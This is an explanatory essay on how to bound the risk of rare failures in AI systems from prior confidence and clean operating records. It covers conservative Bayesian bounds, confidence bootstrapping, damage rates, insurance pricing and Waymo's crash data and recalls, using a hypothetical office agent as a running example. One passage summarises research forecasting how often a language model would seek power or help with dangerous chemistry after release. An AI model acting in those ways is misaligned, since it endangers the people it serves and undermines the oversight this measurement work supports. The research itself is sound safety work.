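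Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), set out the simplest case, in which the system has not yet operated at all. Let qL be the failure rate that the assessor claims, pL the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher, and qH the highest rate that the assessor considers possible if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

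pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

In the example, the claimed failure rate is one in a billion, the assessor is 99% confident in that claim, and the worst-case rate is one in a thousand. The first part of the sum is about one in a billion. The second is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed rate.

Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt. If the manufacturer improved its claim to one in a trillion and the assessor's confidence stayed at 99%, the bound would still be one in 100,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would cut the bound tenfold, as would an independent safeguard that lowered the worst case from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. For the office agent, that safeguard might be ordinary software that blocks all the agent's payments above a fixed sum.

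People sometimes handle doubt about a reliability claim by making a weaker claim instead. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The software of its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the simpler hardware system that backed it up, and the regulators accepted the lower standard. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain.

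In the formula, qH is 1 if nobody can say how far wrong the claim might be. Then 99% confidence in one failure per 100,000 demands supports a bound of only about one in 100, and defending a bound of one in 1,000 would take more than 99.9% confidence. By the calculation that follows, just four demands without a failure bring the bound below one in 1,000, because a system that failed on most demands would be very unlikely to get through four in a row. At Sizewell B, testers ran extensive trials that supported the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence, but only after the regulators had licensed the reactor.

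### How clean operation lowers the bound

Suppose the office agent's owner is 90% confident, from tests before release, that the agent meets the limit of one serious incident per 10,000,000 tasks. The owner is also sure that, even if the agent misses the limit, its rate is no worse than one in 1,000. The chance of a serious incident on the first task is then at most about one in 10,000, which is a thousand times the limit.

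The agent then completes a million tasks without a serious incident. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would have caused about a thousand, so the owner can rule out that rate. The owner still has reason to doubt the claim, however, because the agent could be five or ten times worse than claimed. If the owner keeps qH at one in 1,000 and updates on the record, the 10% doubt shrinks to almost nothing and the original claim looks proven. Strigini and Povyakalo describe how an assumption that was pessimistic before operation can become optimistic afterwards in this way.

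The assessor therefore has to find the failure rate that is worst given the record. Call it q. The chance of n clean tasks, (1 − q)^n, is about e^(−nq) for small q, where e is 2.718. The contribution of this rate to the expected failure rate is proportional to

(1 − pL) × q × e^(−nq)

If q is high, the agent would almost certainly have failed already. If q is very low, the agent does little harm. The product is largest in between, at q = 1/n, where the agent would have caused one failure on average over the length of the record. There, q × e^(−nq) equals 1/(e × n). To turn this into a posterior, the assessor divides by the overall probability of a clean record, which is roughly pL if the doubt is small and a system at the claimed rate would rarely have failed so far. Adding the claimed rate gives the approximate worst case:

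expected failure rate ≤ qL + (1 − pL) / (pL × e × n)

Bishop and Bloomfield earlier derived a bound of the same form for software that starts with N faults. After time t in use, its expected failure rate is at most N/(e × t), and they report that this agrees with a wide range of industrial and experimental data.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails on at most one in 100,000 demands. After 1,000 accident-free demands, the assessor can defend an expected failure rate of one in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed rate. By the approximate formula, reaching twice the claimed rate would take about 9,000 such demands. The rate the assessor can defend never falls below the claimed rate, however long the record.

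For the office agent, the second term is about 0.4 per 10,000,000 tasks, so the bound is about 1.4 per 10,000,000. The table gives the exact results for owners with different amounts of confidence before release, in serious incidents per 10,000,000 tasks, and the owner's limit in that unit is 1.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the limit | Before the first task | After 1 million clean tasks | After 10 million clean tasks |
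|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The record of the first million tasks is strong evidence that the agent is not extremely dangerous, a possibility that tests before release had not ruled out. But every owner in the third column has the same record, so the difference between 12 and 1.4 comes entirely from what they knew before release. The standard priors, which use no such knowledge, give 10 and 5.

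The clean record adds even less to the owner's confidence that the agent meets its limit. That confidence stays at 90%, because in the least favourable case the remaining 10% probability is on an agent only just above the limit, which is practically as likely to complete a million clean tasks as one exactly at the limit. Confidence rose to 96% in the earlier example only because that assessor assumed that an unacceptable agent must be ten times too dangerous. Zhao and colleagues warn against this kind of mistake. The prior that gives the most pessimistic expected failure rate is not the one that gives the lowest confidence in a limit, and an assessor who uses one in place of the other will be too optimistic.

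Most of the assurance behind the bound of 1.4 per 10,000,000 comes from evidence gathered before release, and much of that evidence is safety testing, which weakens the manager's case for testing less. The bound is also still above the owner's limit of one per 10,000,000. To get below it, the owner would need to start from a stricter claim. With 90% prior confidence in a rate of one per 100,000,000, the same million tasks would give a bound of about 0.5 per 10,000,000, half the limit.

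### What strong prior confidence is worth

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death assumes no prior knowledge of the driverless car, so it requires a record that an unacceptable car would have only a 1 in 20 chance of achieving. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor with strong prior confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is acceptable has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds.

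Before any test on public roads, the assessor must be 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, with at most one death in about 9 billion miles. The test then supports 95% confidence in a much weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the hundredfold improvement needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock require. A conservative calculation with a weak prior can therefore require more test miles than one with no prior.

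A death during the road test would also increase the required mileage more for the conservative assessor. To support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles after one death, the standard method requires 243 million miles, while the conservative method with the 90% prior requires 3.9 billion. Much of the benefit of the strong prior therefore depends on a record with no deaths.

For the office agent, the corresponding prior is 90% confidence in at most one serious incident per billion tasks. The owner would then need about 7.5 million clean tasks, instead of 30 million, to be 95% confident that the agent meets its limit of one per 10 million. The million tasks it has completed raise the owner's confidence from 90% to just under 91%.

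Justifying such a prior is much harder. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called the problem of supporting strong enough priors for driverless cars unsolved. In 2020 they suggested checking what fraction of earlier systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. They also saw promise in simple safety devices without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much.

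An office agent built on a language model presents the same difficulty. A hard cap on payments is simple enough to verify, and it could justify great confidence that no single payment will exceed $100,000. But it wouldn't stop the agent from making a thousand smaller payments to a fraudster or deleting a customer's records. For those hazards, the owner has to rely on tests of the agent itself. As Kaur's calculations showed, even several thousand clean tests provide little evidence about harms as rare as one in a million, let alone one in a billion.

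### Confidence bootstrapping

An agent's owner may not be able to be certain about its whole working life, but can authorise its operation in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, analyse the common practice of starting small and expanding as long as nothing goes wrong, which they call *confidence bootstrapping*. Limited confidence justifies limited operation, which then justifies further operation if no incidents occur.

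Their calculation starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all and will therefore never cause an accident. As before, they assume the least favourable failure rate for the case in which it does have faults. They then ask how much further the system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen level, and call this amount the *confidence horizon*. It turns out to be a fixed multiple of the clean operation so far:

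confidence horizon = k × past operation

The multiple k depends on the owner's prior confidence that the system is free of dangerous faults and on how sure the owner wants to be of avoiding an accident. With 92% prior confidence, the owner can be 95% confident of no accident during five times as much operation as the system has already completed. With 82%, the owner can be 95% confident only for a period as long as the past operation. Littlewood and Strigini's completely ignorant assessor had only an even chance of getting through such a period without an accident. To be 95% confident over a period a hundred times as long as the past operation, the owner needs about 95% prior confidence.

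Suppose that a hundred copies of the office agent completed the million tasks in one year, and that the owner can defend the 92%. The confidence horizon is then 5,000,000 tasks, which is five years at the present pace. If the owner puts 10,000 copies to work, they will complete those tasks in 18 days. If all goes well, the record will then cover 6,000,000 tasks and the new horizon will be 30,000,000, six times the old one, but at the faster pace the owner will have less than four months to notice a problem instead of five years.

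Bishop and colleagues work this out for vehicle fleets. With a constant number of vehicles and k = 5, one clean year supports five more. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon becomes

(√(k + 1) − 1) × time elapsed

which after one year is only about 1.45 years. Doubling production after five years cuts the horizon at once from 7.2 years to 5.8.

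The calculation also shows how an owner can expand more safely. In another example from the paper, five vehicles operate on a closed site for two years, which gives a horizon of ten years. When the manufacturer starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. Both plans eventually reach the same rate of production, but the slower start leaves more time to discover a problem.

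Aviation may already work this way. A new type of airliner might complete about a thousand test flights before certification, whereas the A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that certifiers at first need confidence only in perhaps six months of flights by a small fleet, not in every flight the type will ever make. Those six months then support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. The paper offers this as a theory to be checked against certifiers' judgements and the history of aviation software, so it explains how certification could be rational but doesn't prove that certifiers reason this way.

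### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman, who criticised Kalra and Paddock's calculation as dated, also rejects bootstrapping. In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that it exposes people on public roads to undue risk, as do arguments that rely on a system being "probably perfect". He raised the same objection to phased software updates, in which a company sends a new version to a few vehicles first and to the rest if nothing goes wrong.

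His objection has some force. An owner with 92% confidence accepts up to an 8% chance that the system has dangerous faults, which may be discovered through an accident. If a hundred developers released systems with equally well-founded confidence, as many as eight of those systems could be faulty. A small fleet exposes fewer people in the meantime, but that does little for pedestrians near the first ten cars, who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

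Koopman proposes to bootstrap on the safety case instead of on accident-free miles. While the car operates, its developer would keep measuring whether each part of that case holds. Koopman's 2021 slides list possible measurements, including how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often its sensors miss an object, and how many defects maintenance finds. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) calls this approach to deployment "positive trust balance". The later slides base it on engineering rigour, validation, feedback from the field and safety culture.

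Like near misses, these warning signs can happen often enough to expose a false safety argument long before the first serious incident. But using them requires knowing how they relate to serious harm. The office agent might never pay an unapproved account and still cause a disaster in a way its safety case doesn't cover.

The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests, because the method in the 2022 paper by Bishop and colleagues needs a defensible prior, and a well-tested safety case is the most plausible source of one. They still differ on whether a calculated risk to the public is acceptable once that prior exists. Such a risk may be easier to accept for an office agent than for a car, since the agent's first customers can consent to a trial and the owner can compensate them for lost money. It would be harder to accept for an agent that controls medical equipment.

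### The conditions that the authors attach

Bishop and colleagues restrict their method to cases where neither the system nor its use changes. They consider this realistic for a vehicle in a mine or factory, but for a mass-market driverless car it holds only over the short periods between updates, unless the developer can show that each update leaves the car at least as safe. The past operation must also be a fair sample of the future. A car that has driven only in summer provides no basis for predictions about winter, and a single test car can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive.

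The assumption that a system may have no dangerous faults suits only very simple systems. For a complex one, the assessor can instead use a failure rate so low that it hardly matters within the horizon. The owner's limit is too high for this. An agent exactly at the limit would have a 39% chance of causing a serious incident in the next 5,000,000 tasks, so the owner could not claim a horizon of that length with 95% confidence. At one incident per billion tasks, the chance would be 0.5%, small enough to ignore. The owner would therefore need 92% confidence in a rate a hundred times lower than the one it tolerates.

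A single accident destroys all the confidence the method has built up. According to the paper, this is reasonable early on, because a car that is supposed to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres should not have one in its first 100,000. Later it becomes too harsh, since even an acceptable car will eventually have an accident if it drives far enough. The developer also cannot assume that repairing the fault restores the earlier confidence. In the paper's view, repairs to machine learning systems may push the failure rate up and down without any lasting improvement.

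Their last condition bears on the manager's proposal. If an assessor starts with a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands and adds only clean operation, the method will never support a better figure, even after a billion demands without a failure. To support a better one, the developer has to strengthen the original claim while the fleet operates, using other evidence such as more extensive simulation and proofs that the system can't violate particular safety rules. Confidence bootstrapping is therefore a method for deciding how fast to expand a system's use, and it depends on the developer continuing to test during the expansion.

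## Methods for estimating damage rates

An owner who knows how often an agent fails still needs to know how much each failure costs, which is the subject of premise 5 in the manager's argument. The *damage rate* combines the two:

damage rate = failure rate × average severity

If the office agent caused one serious incident per 10 million tasks and each cost $200,000, serious incidents would cost 2 cents per task. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, similarly define an AI system's risk as the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over a stated period. The damage rate is that sum per task, mile or hour.

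### How a clean record can hide most of the damage

Actuaries often describe losses with a *compound Poisson model*. Incidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, so the number of incidents in n tasks follows a Poisson distribution with an average of nλ. Each incident then has a cost, X, which varies from one incident to the next. Writing E for an average, the total loss has

expected value = n × λ × E[X]

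variance = n × λ × E[X²]

Because the variance depends on the square of the cost, a few enormous losses can make the total almost unpredictable.

Suppose an agent makes a $1,000 payment error once in 100,000 tasks and causes a $1 billion disaster once in a billion tasks. On average, the payment errors cost 1 cent per task and the disasters cost $1 per task. Over a million tasks, the owner should see about ten payment errors, with total losses of about $10,000, give or take $3,000. But 99.9% of records of that length contain no disaster. An owner who divides past losses by the number of tasks will therefore almost always estimate the average loss at about 1 cent per task, when it is $1.01.

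A record without incidents limits the damage rate only if something else limits how much an incident can cost. By the rule of three, a million tasks without a serious incident put the rate at no more than 3 serious incidents per million tasks, with 95% confidence. If no incident can cost more than $200,000, serious incidents cost at most 60 cents per task on average. If the agent controls a treasury of $1 billion and could lose all of it, the limit is $3,000 per task.

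Past losses can mislead even when there are plenty of them. A distribution of losses has a *heavy tail* if very large losses are rare, but not rare enough to ignore when calculating the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the average of past losses tends to keep rising as the record grows.

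Suppose that m is $1,000 and α is 1.1, which makes the true average $11,000. An owner with 1,000 incidents on record would typically calculate an average of about $6,000. More than half of the expected loss comes from incidents larger than the largest one in a typical record of that length. Occasionally a record will include a very large loss that pushes the calculated average far above $11,000, but most owners will underestimate the true average.

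Limiting the size of losses helps more here than a longer record. If payment software caps each loss at $100,000, the true average loss falls to about $4,700, and the owner can estimate it from far fewer incidents.

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares severe car crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the Powerball jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so a million tickets will probably not include a winner. Yet a $300 million jackpot adds about $1 to the average value of a ticket. Koopman also uses "heavy tail" in another sense, to mean the huge variety of rare situations that a car can meet on the road. Each is too unlikely to matter by itself, but together they are a substantial risk. If the office agent can fail on a thousand kinds of strange invoice, and each kind turns up once in a billion tasks, it will meet one of them about once in a million tasks,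 and fixing that one would lower the failure rate by only 0.1%.

### Counting losses and near misses

The simplest way to estimate a damage rate is to sort incidents into severity classes, multiply each class's rate by its average cost and add up the results. Suppose the office agent's million tasks included 120 errors that cost $50 on average and six that cost $5,000, for a total of $36,000, or 3.6 cents per task. No error cost more than $100,000, but an owner who enters zero for that class assumes that such losses never happen. If the owner instead enters the upper bound of 60 cents per task, the class adds about 17 times as much to the estimate as all the known losses combined.

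Money is also an awkward unit for injuries. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the usual practice in the oil and gas industry, where its author worked. Engineers often multiply financial losses by their probabilities, but they sort injuries into broad classes, such as first aid, hospitalisation, long-term disability and death, and round their probabilities to the nearest factor of ten. MIRI opposes building superhuman AI until people know how to do so safely.

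Near misses can help to estimate the loss rate for a class with no recorded losses. The owner needs to know how often near misses occur and what fraction of similar events end in harm. Suppose the agent approved forty forged invoices in its million tasks and the bank blocked every transfer. If the bank lets through one in 200 such transfers, the agent should cause an average of 0.2 losses per million tasks. That is two per 10 million, twice the owner's limit, even though the agent has caused no losses so far. At $150,000 per loss, the damage rate is 3 cents per task.

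Forty near misses are enough to estimate their frequency to within about a third, but the bank's estimate that it misses one case in 200 may be little more than a guess. If it really misses one in 20, the damage rate is ten times higher. The method also can't account for disasters that have no recognisable near misses.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had two near misses of this kind in San Antonio in April 2026. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater swept an empty taxi into a creek sixteen days after another empty one got stuck in high water. Neither event adds to Waymo's injury rate, but as Koopman puts it, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." A near-miss estimate would be the frequency of such events multiplied by the chance that someone is in the car and the chance that the person drowns.

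### Event trees

An *event tree* follows a dangerous event past each safeguard and multiplies the probabilities that the safeguards fail. Suppose that one task in 1,000 involves a forged invoice, the agent approves 4% of these, and the bank fails to block one in 200 of the resulting transfers. An accountant reviews payments every day but fails to recover one bad payment in ten. The rate of lasting losses is then

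1/1,000 × 4/100 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 0.2 per 10,000,000 tasks

which is a fifth of the owner's limit. At $150,000 each, these losses cost 0.3 cents per task. The attraction of the method is that the owner could never observe such a low rate directly but can measure each step in a few hundred or a few thousand trials.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and they may not. Suppose that one forged invoice in 1,000 is good enough to fool the agent, the bank and the accountant. Those invoices alone would cause ten losses per 10,000,000 tasks, fifty times the tree's estimate. A safeguard may also have stopped working. MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. If the accountant has stopped looking closely because there was never anything to find, the tree still includes a review that no longer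 happens. Testing a safeguard less because it has never been needed makes such hidden failures more likely. The tree also omits any danger that its builders did not think of.

### Simulating rare failures

Engineers can make rare dangers common in a simulator and then correct for having done so. This method, *importance sampling*, requires a realistic simulator and an estimate of how often each situation occurs in real use. If m is the number of simulated tasks, p(x) is the real frequency of situation x, and q(x) is its frequency in the simulator, then

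estimated damage rate = (1/m) × sum of [p(x)/q(x)] × loss(x)

Suppose a certain kind of fraudulent contract arrives once in a million tasks. Engineers run 10,000 simulated tasks and include the contract in 1,000 of them. This makes the contract 100,000 times as common as in reality, so each of those 1,000 tasks gets a weight of 1/100,000. If the agent mishandles 30 of the contracts at a cost of $200,000 each, the estimate is 3 losses per 100 million tasks, or 0.6 cents per task. Finding 30 such failures by simulating ordinary work would take about a billion tasks.

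The estimated damage rate depends on p(x), the probability that situation x arises. If a contract that triggers damage arrives once in 100,000 tasks instead of once in a million, the damage rate is ten times higher, and an owner who has seen only one or two such contracts can't tell these frequencies apart. The estimate also omits situations that nobody thought to simulate.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used small language models to test two kinds of methods for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the rare output and corrected for the search. The other kind fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated it. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

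### Forecasting what a model will do at scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, Mu et al., 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from a small test to the much larger number of requests a model receives after release. Testers first estimate each test request's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They can estimate this chance, which can be tiny, by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is producing a particular harmful text, they can instead calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that text.

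The highest elicitation probability in a batch, p, rises in a regular way with the size of the batch. On the scale

−ln(−ln p)

it increases roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. A developer can fit the line to the test results and extend it.

Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test requests has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the worst of 10,000 has one in a million. Extending the line gives one in 10,000 for the worst of 100,000 requests and about one in 60 for the worst of ten million. If the developer had put each of the 10,000 test requests to the model only once, the test would have had at least a 99% chance of being clean, even though the elicitation probabilities of those same requests could be used to predict harmful answers after release.

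Jones and colleagues found that forecasts extrapolated from test results could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The forecasts hold only if real users make the same kinds of requests as the testers and the straight-line trend seen in testing continues at larger numbers of requests. Because they predict behaviour rather than harm, the developer must still estimate how often a dangerous answer leads to an injury or a loss, and how large it would be, to get a damage rate.

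### How insurers reward a clean record

Insurers adjust a customer's premium to the customer's own claims, a practice called *experience rating*. A new customer pays the average for similar customers, and the customer's own record counts for more as its exposure grows. The weight on that record is its *credibility*:

Z = n/(n + k)

estimated claim rate = Z × customer's own rate + (1 − Z) × group average

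Here n is the customer's exposure, and k is the random variation in each customer's claims divided by the variation between customers' true rates. If customers' true rates are similar, k is large and a customer's own record has little effect on its estimated rate. A customer without claims has an observed rate of zero, so its estimated rate is below the group average by the fraction Z.

The office agent's insurer can use the formula to calculate how much to discount the premium after a million tasks without a claim. Suppose the standard deviation of insured agents' true claim rates equals their average. Then k is the number of tasks in which an average agent has one claim. Serious incidents average one per 10,000,000 tasks, so k is 10,000,000 and Z is about 9%. Small errors average one per 10,000 tasks, so k is 10,000 and Z is about 99%. The insurer would therefore take 99% off the part of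 the premium that covers small errors and 9% off the part that covers serious incidents.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies the formula to 648 Waymo crashes, many of them minor, in about 116 million miles. The credibility of each city's record ranges from 0.12 for Austin, with 7 million miles, to 0.46 for Phoenix, with 47 million, which implies that k is about 56 million miles. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, but the formula reduces this to 6.12 because most of the weight is on the four-city average of 5.59. Insurers using the formula therefore give little weight to a short record, whether it is good or bad.

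The main weakness is that the group average has to come from comparable customers, and there may be none for a new kind of AI agent. Jang also forecasts crash rates for cities where Waymo has no record in the data, based on their similarity to the four cities that do. The forecast for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. This is below the lowest actual rate among the four cities, 2.90, and the forecast seems to leave out the effect of the main software version, which raises the crash rate about sixfold in Jang's model.

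A low premium is also poor evidence that disasters are unlikely. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $5 million or $1 billion. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also notes that insurers can monitor their customers and make cover conditional on safety practices. An insurer can therefore lower the premium for a clean record without reducing its scrutiny.

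### Waymo's record

Waymo has one of the largest public safety records of any AI system that could kill people. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers by Waymo's researchers. Over the first 7.1 million miles, the taxis had 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries per mile than human drivers, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A later study covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96% and the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

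Waymo itself updates the comparison, using the same methods. The table shows the number of crashes that its latest rates and percentages imply over 271.3 million miles. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes over that distance at Waymo's true rate.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 157 to 212 |
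| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 63 to 100 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |

The taxis have driven enough to give firm estimates for injuries in general and for airbag deployments. They clearly have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but their own rate of these crashes is uncertain. The top of the interval for that rate is 14 times the bottom.

Waymo has driven too few miles to show whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths. With even one death, the fleet would need more miles, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most one death about 20% of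 the time. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

If an injury crash costs $50,000 on average and a death costs $10 million, injury crashes at Waymo's rate cost about 3 cents per mile, and deaths at the national rate for human drivers would cost about 11 cents. Waymo's death rate may well be much lower than that, but there isn't yet enough evidence to estimate it, so deaths could still be the largest part of the damage rate.

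Clean records in the same data deserve very different amounts of trust. Waymo reports no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 54. By the rule of three, its true rate is at most about 6% of theirs. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries and calls this a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have averaged only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles that Waymo drove there, and would have had none 15% of the time, so the Atlanta record is very weak evidence of a reduction.

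In a study led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, Waymo's taxis had no bodily injury insurance claims over 3.8 million miles, and Waymo describes such claims as "completely eliminated". Jang reports that a later study found two such claims over 25.3 million miles, 92% fewer than for human drivers. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 74% chance of driving 3.8 million miles without a claim. Human drivers would have had about four claims over the same distance, so the early record was good evidence that the taxis were safer than people, but not that they would never injure anyone.

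### Choosing the human benchmark

The percentages depend on which human drivers Waymo compares itself with. Waymo uses police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. The choice of area has a large effect because the human rate of crashes with reported injuries is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

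A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles in them. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in such crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it has to compare them with the higher figure for human drivers. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

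Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to comparing a new taxi full of safety equipment, driving slowly on good roads, with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with newer cars, and Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

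Both positions are reasonable. A customer deciding between a taxi and driving home sober in a new car needs a stricter benchmark than a city estimating the effect on its total injuries. But the choice of benchmark can't account for the whole difference, because the human injury rate would have to be more than five times too high before Waymo's advantage disappeared.

### What the recalls revealed

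While these averages were improving, Waymo repeatedly had to recall its software:

- In December 2025, it issued a recall because its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin listed 19 violations, including at least five after a software update that was supposed to fix the problem.
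- In May 2026, it recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down at a flooded road but fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).
- In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which taxis drove into closed construction zones on freeways, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes.
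- In November, it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eleven further incidents in October and November. California had just barred the taxis from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

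On the same day in November, Waymo filed a separate recall over how its taxis respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. A taxi had stopped at an officer's signal, then driven into another vehicle after it no longer detected the officer.

These problems barely show in the injury rates. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the problem with closed freeway lanes in the November recall, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. For school buses, exposure should be measured by how often the taxis meet a stopped bus with children around it, not by the 271.3 million miles. An error there can kill a child even if it adds almost nothing to the average. Federal regulators are investigating whether the school bus update worked, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after it.

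Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and argues that they are unacceptable even when the average is good. He imagines that driverless cars cut annual road deaths in the United States from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car that was speeding through a red light. Few people would accept those cars, despite the lower total. His objection that software updates make past data less reliable also applies to Waymo's record.

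Waymo uses tests and a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses crash data only afterwards, as a check. It combines the miles driven by different versions because dividing them up would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and says that researchers who study automatic braking and similar systems do the same. It also publishes results for different road users, reporting 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 86% fewer with injured cyclists and 82% fewer with injured motorcyclists.

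Those figures are good evidence against the broad version of Koopman's worry, that driverless cars make passengers safer at the expense of pedestrians. They can't settle the narrower version, because a problem confined to children near school buses wouldn't show up in figures for all pedestrians. Waymo learned of that problem through an investigation and complaints about individual violations. Its first answer also matters for the manager's proposal, because it shows that a company with this much operating experience doesn't treat its record as a substitute for testing.

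### What other industries tolerate

A damage rate is useful only when compared with a rate people are willing to accept. Zamalloa-Chion (2025) used a language model to help collect such limits from many industries in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, so anyone relying on a particular figure should check it against the original standard. The figures for refineries and crewed spaceflight in the table come from MIRI.

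| Activity | Event | Tolerated level |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Catastrophic failure | Below 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| Electronic safety systems, strictest grade | Dangerous failure | 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Nuclear reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year, depending on the country |
| Refineries | One death from a single hazard | Roughly 1 in 10,000 per year |
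| Crewed spaceflight (NASA) | Loss of the crew | 1 in 270 per mission |

NASA's limit is loose because everyone involved knows the danger and considers the mission worth it, whereas pedestrians near a driverless car have not agreed to take the risk.

Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each severity class of failure. They tolerate up to one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours, and the tolerated rate falls a hundredfold with each step up in severity, to major, hazardous and then catastrophic. Separate limits stop an airline from offsetting a crash by preventing thousands of delays, which a single damage rate would allow. Koopman wants separate requirements for driverless cars too. The cars would have to do at least as well as human drivers overall, obey the rules of the road and avoid increasing the danger to any identifiable group, and a good result on one requirement could not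 make up for a bad result on another.

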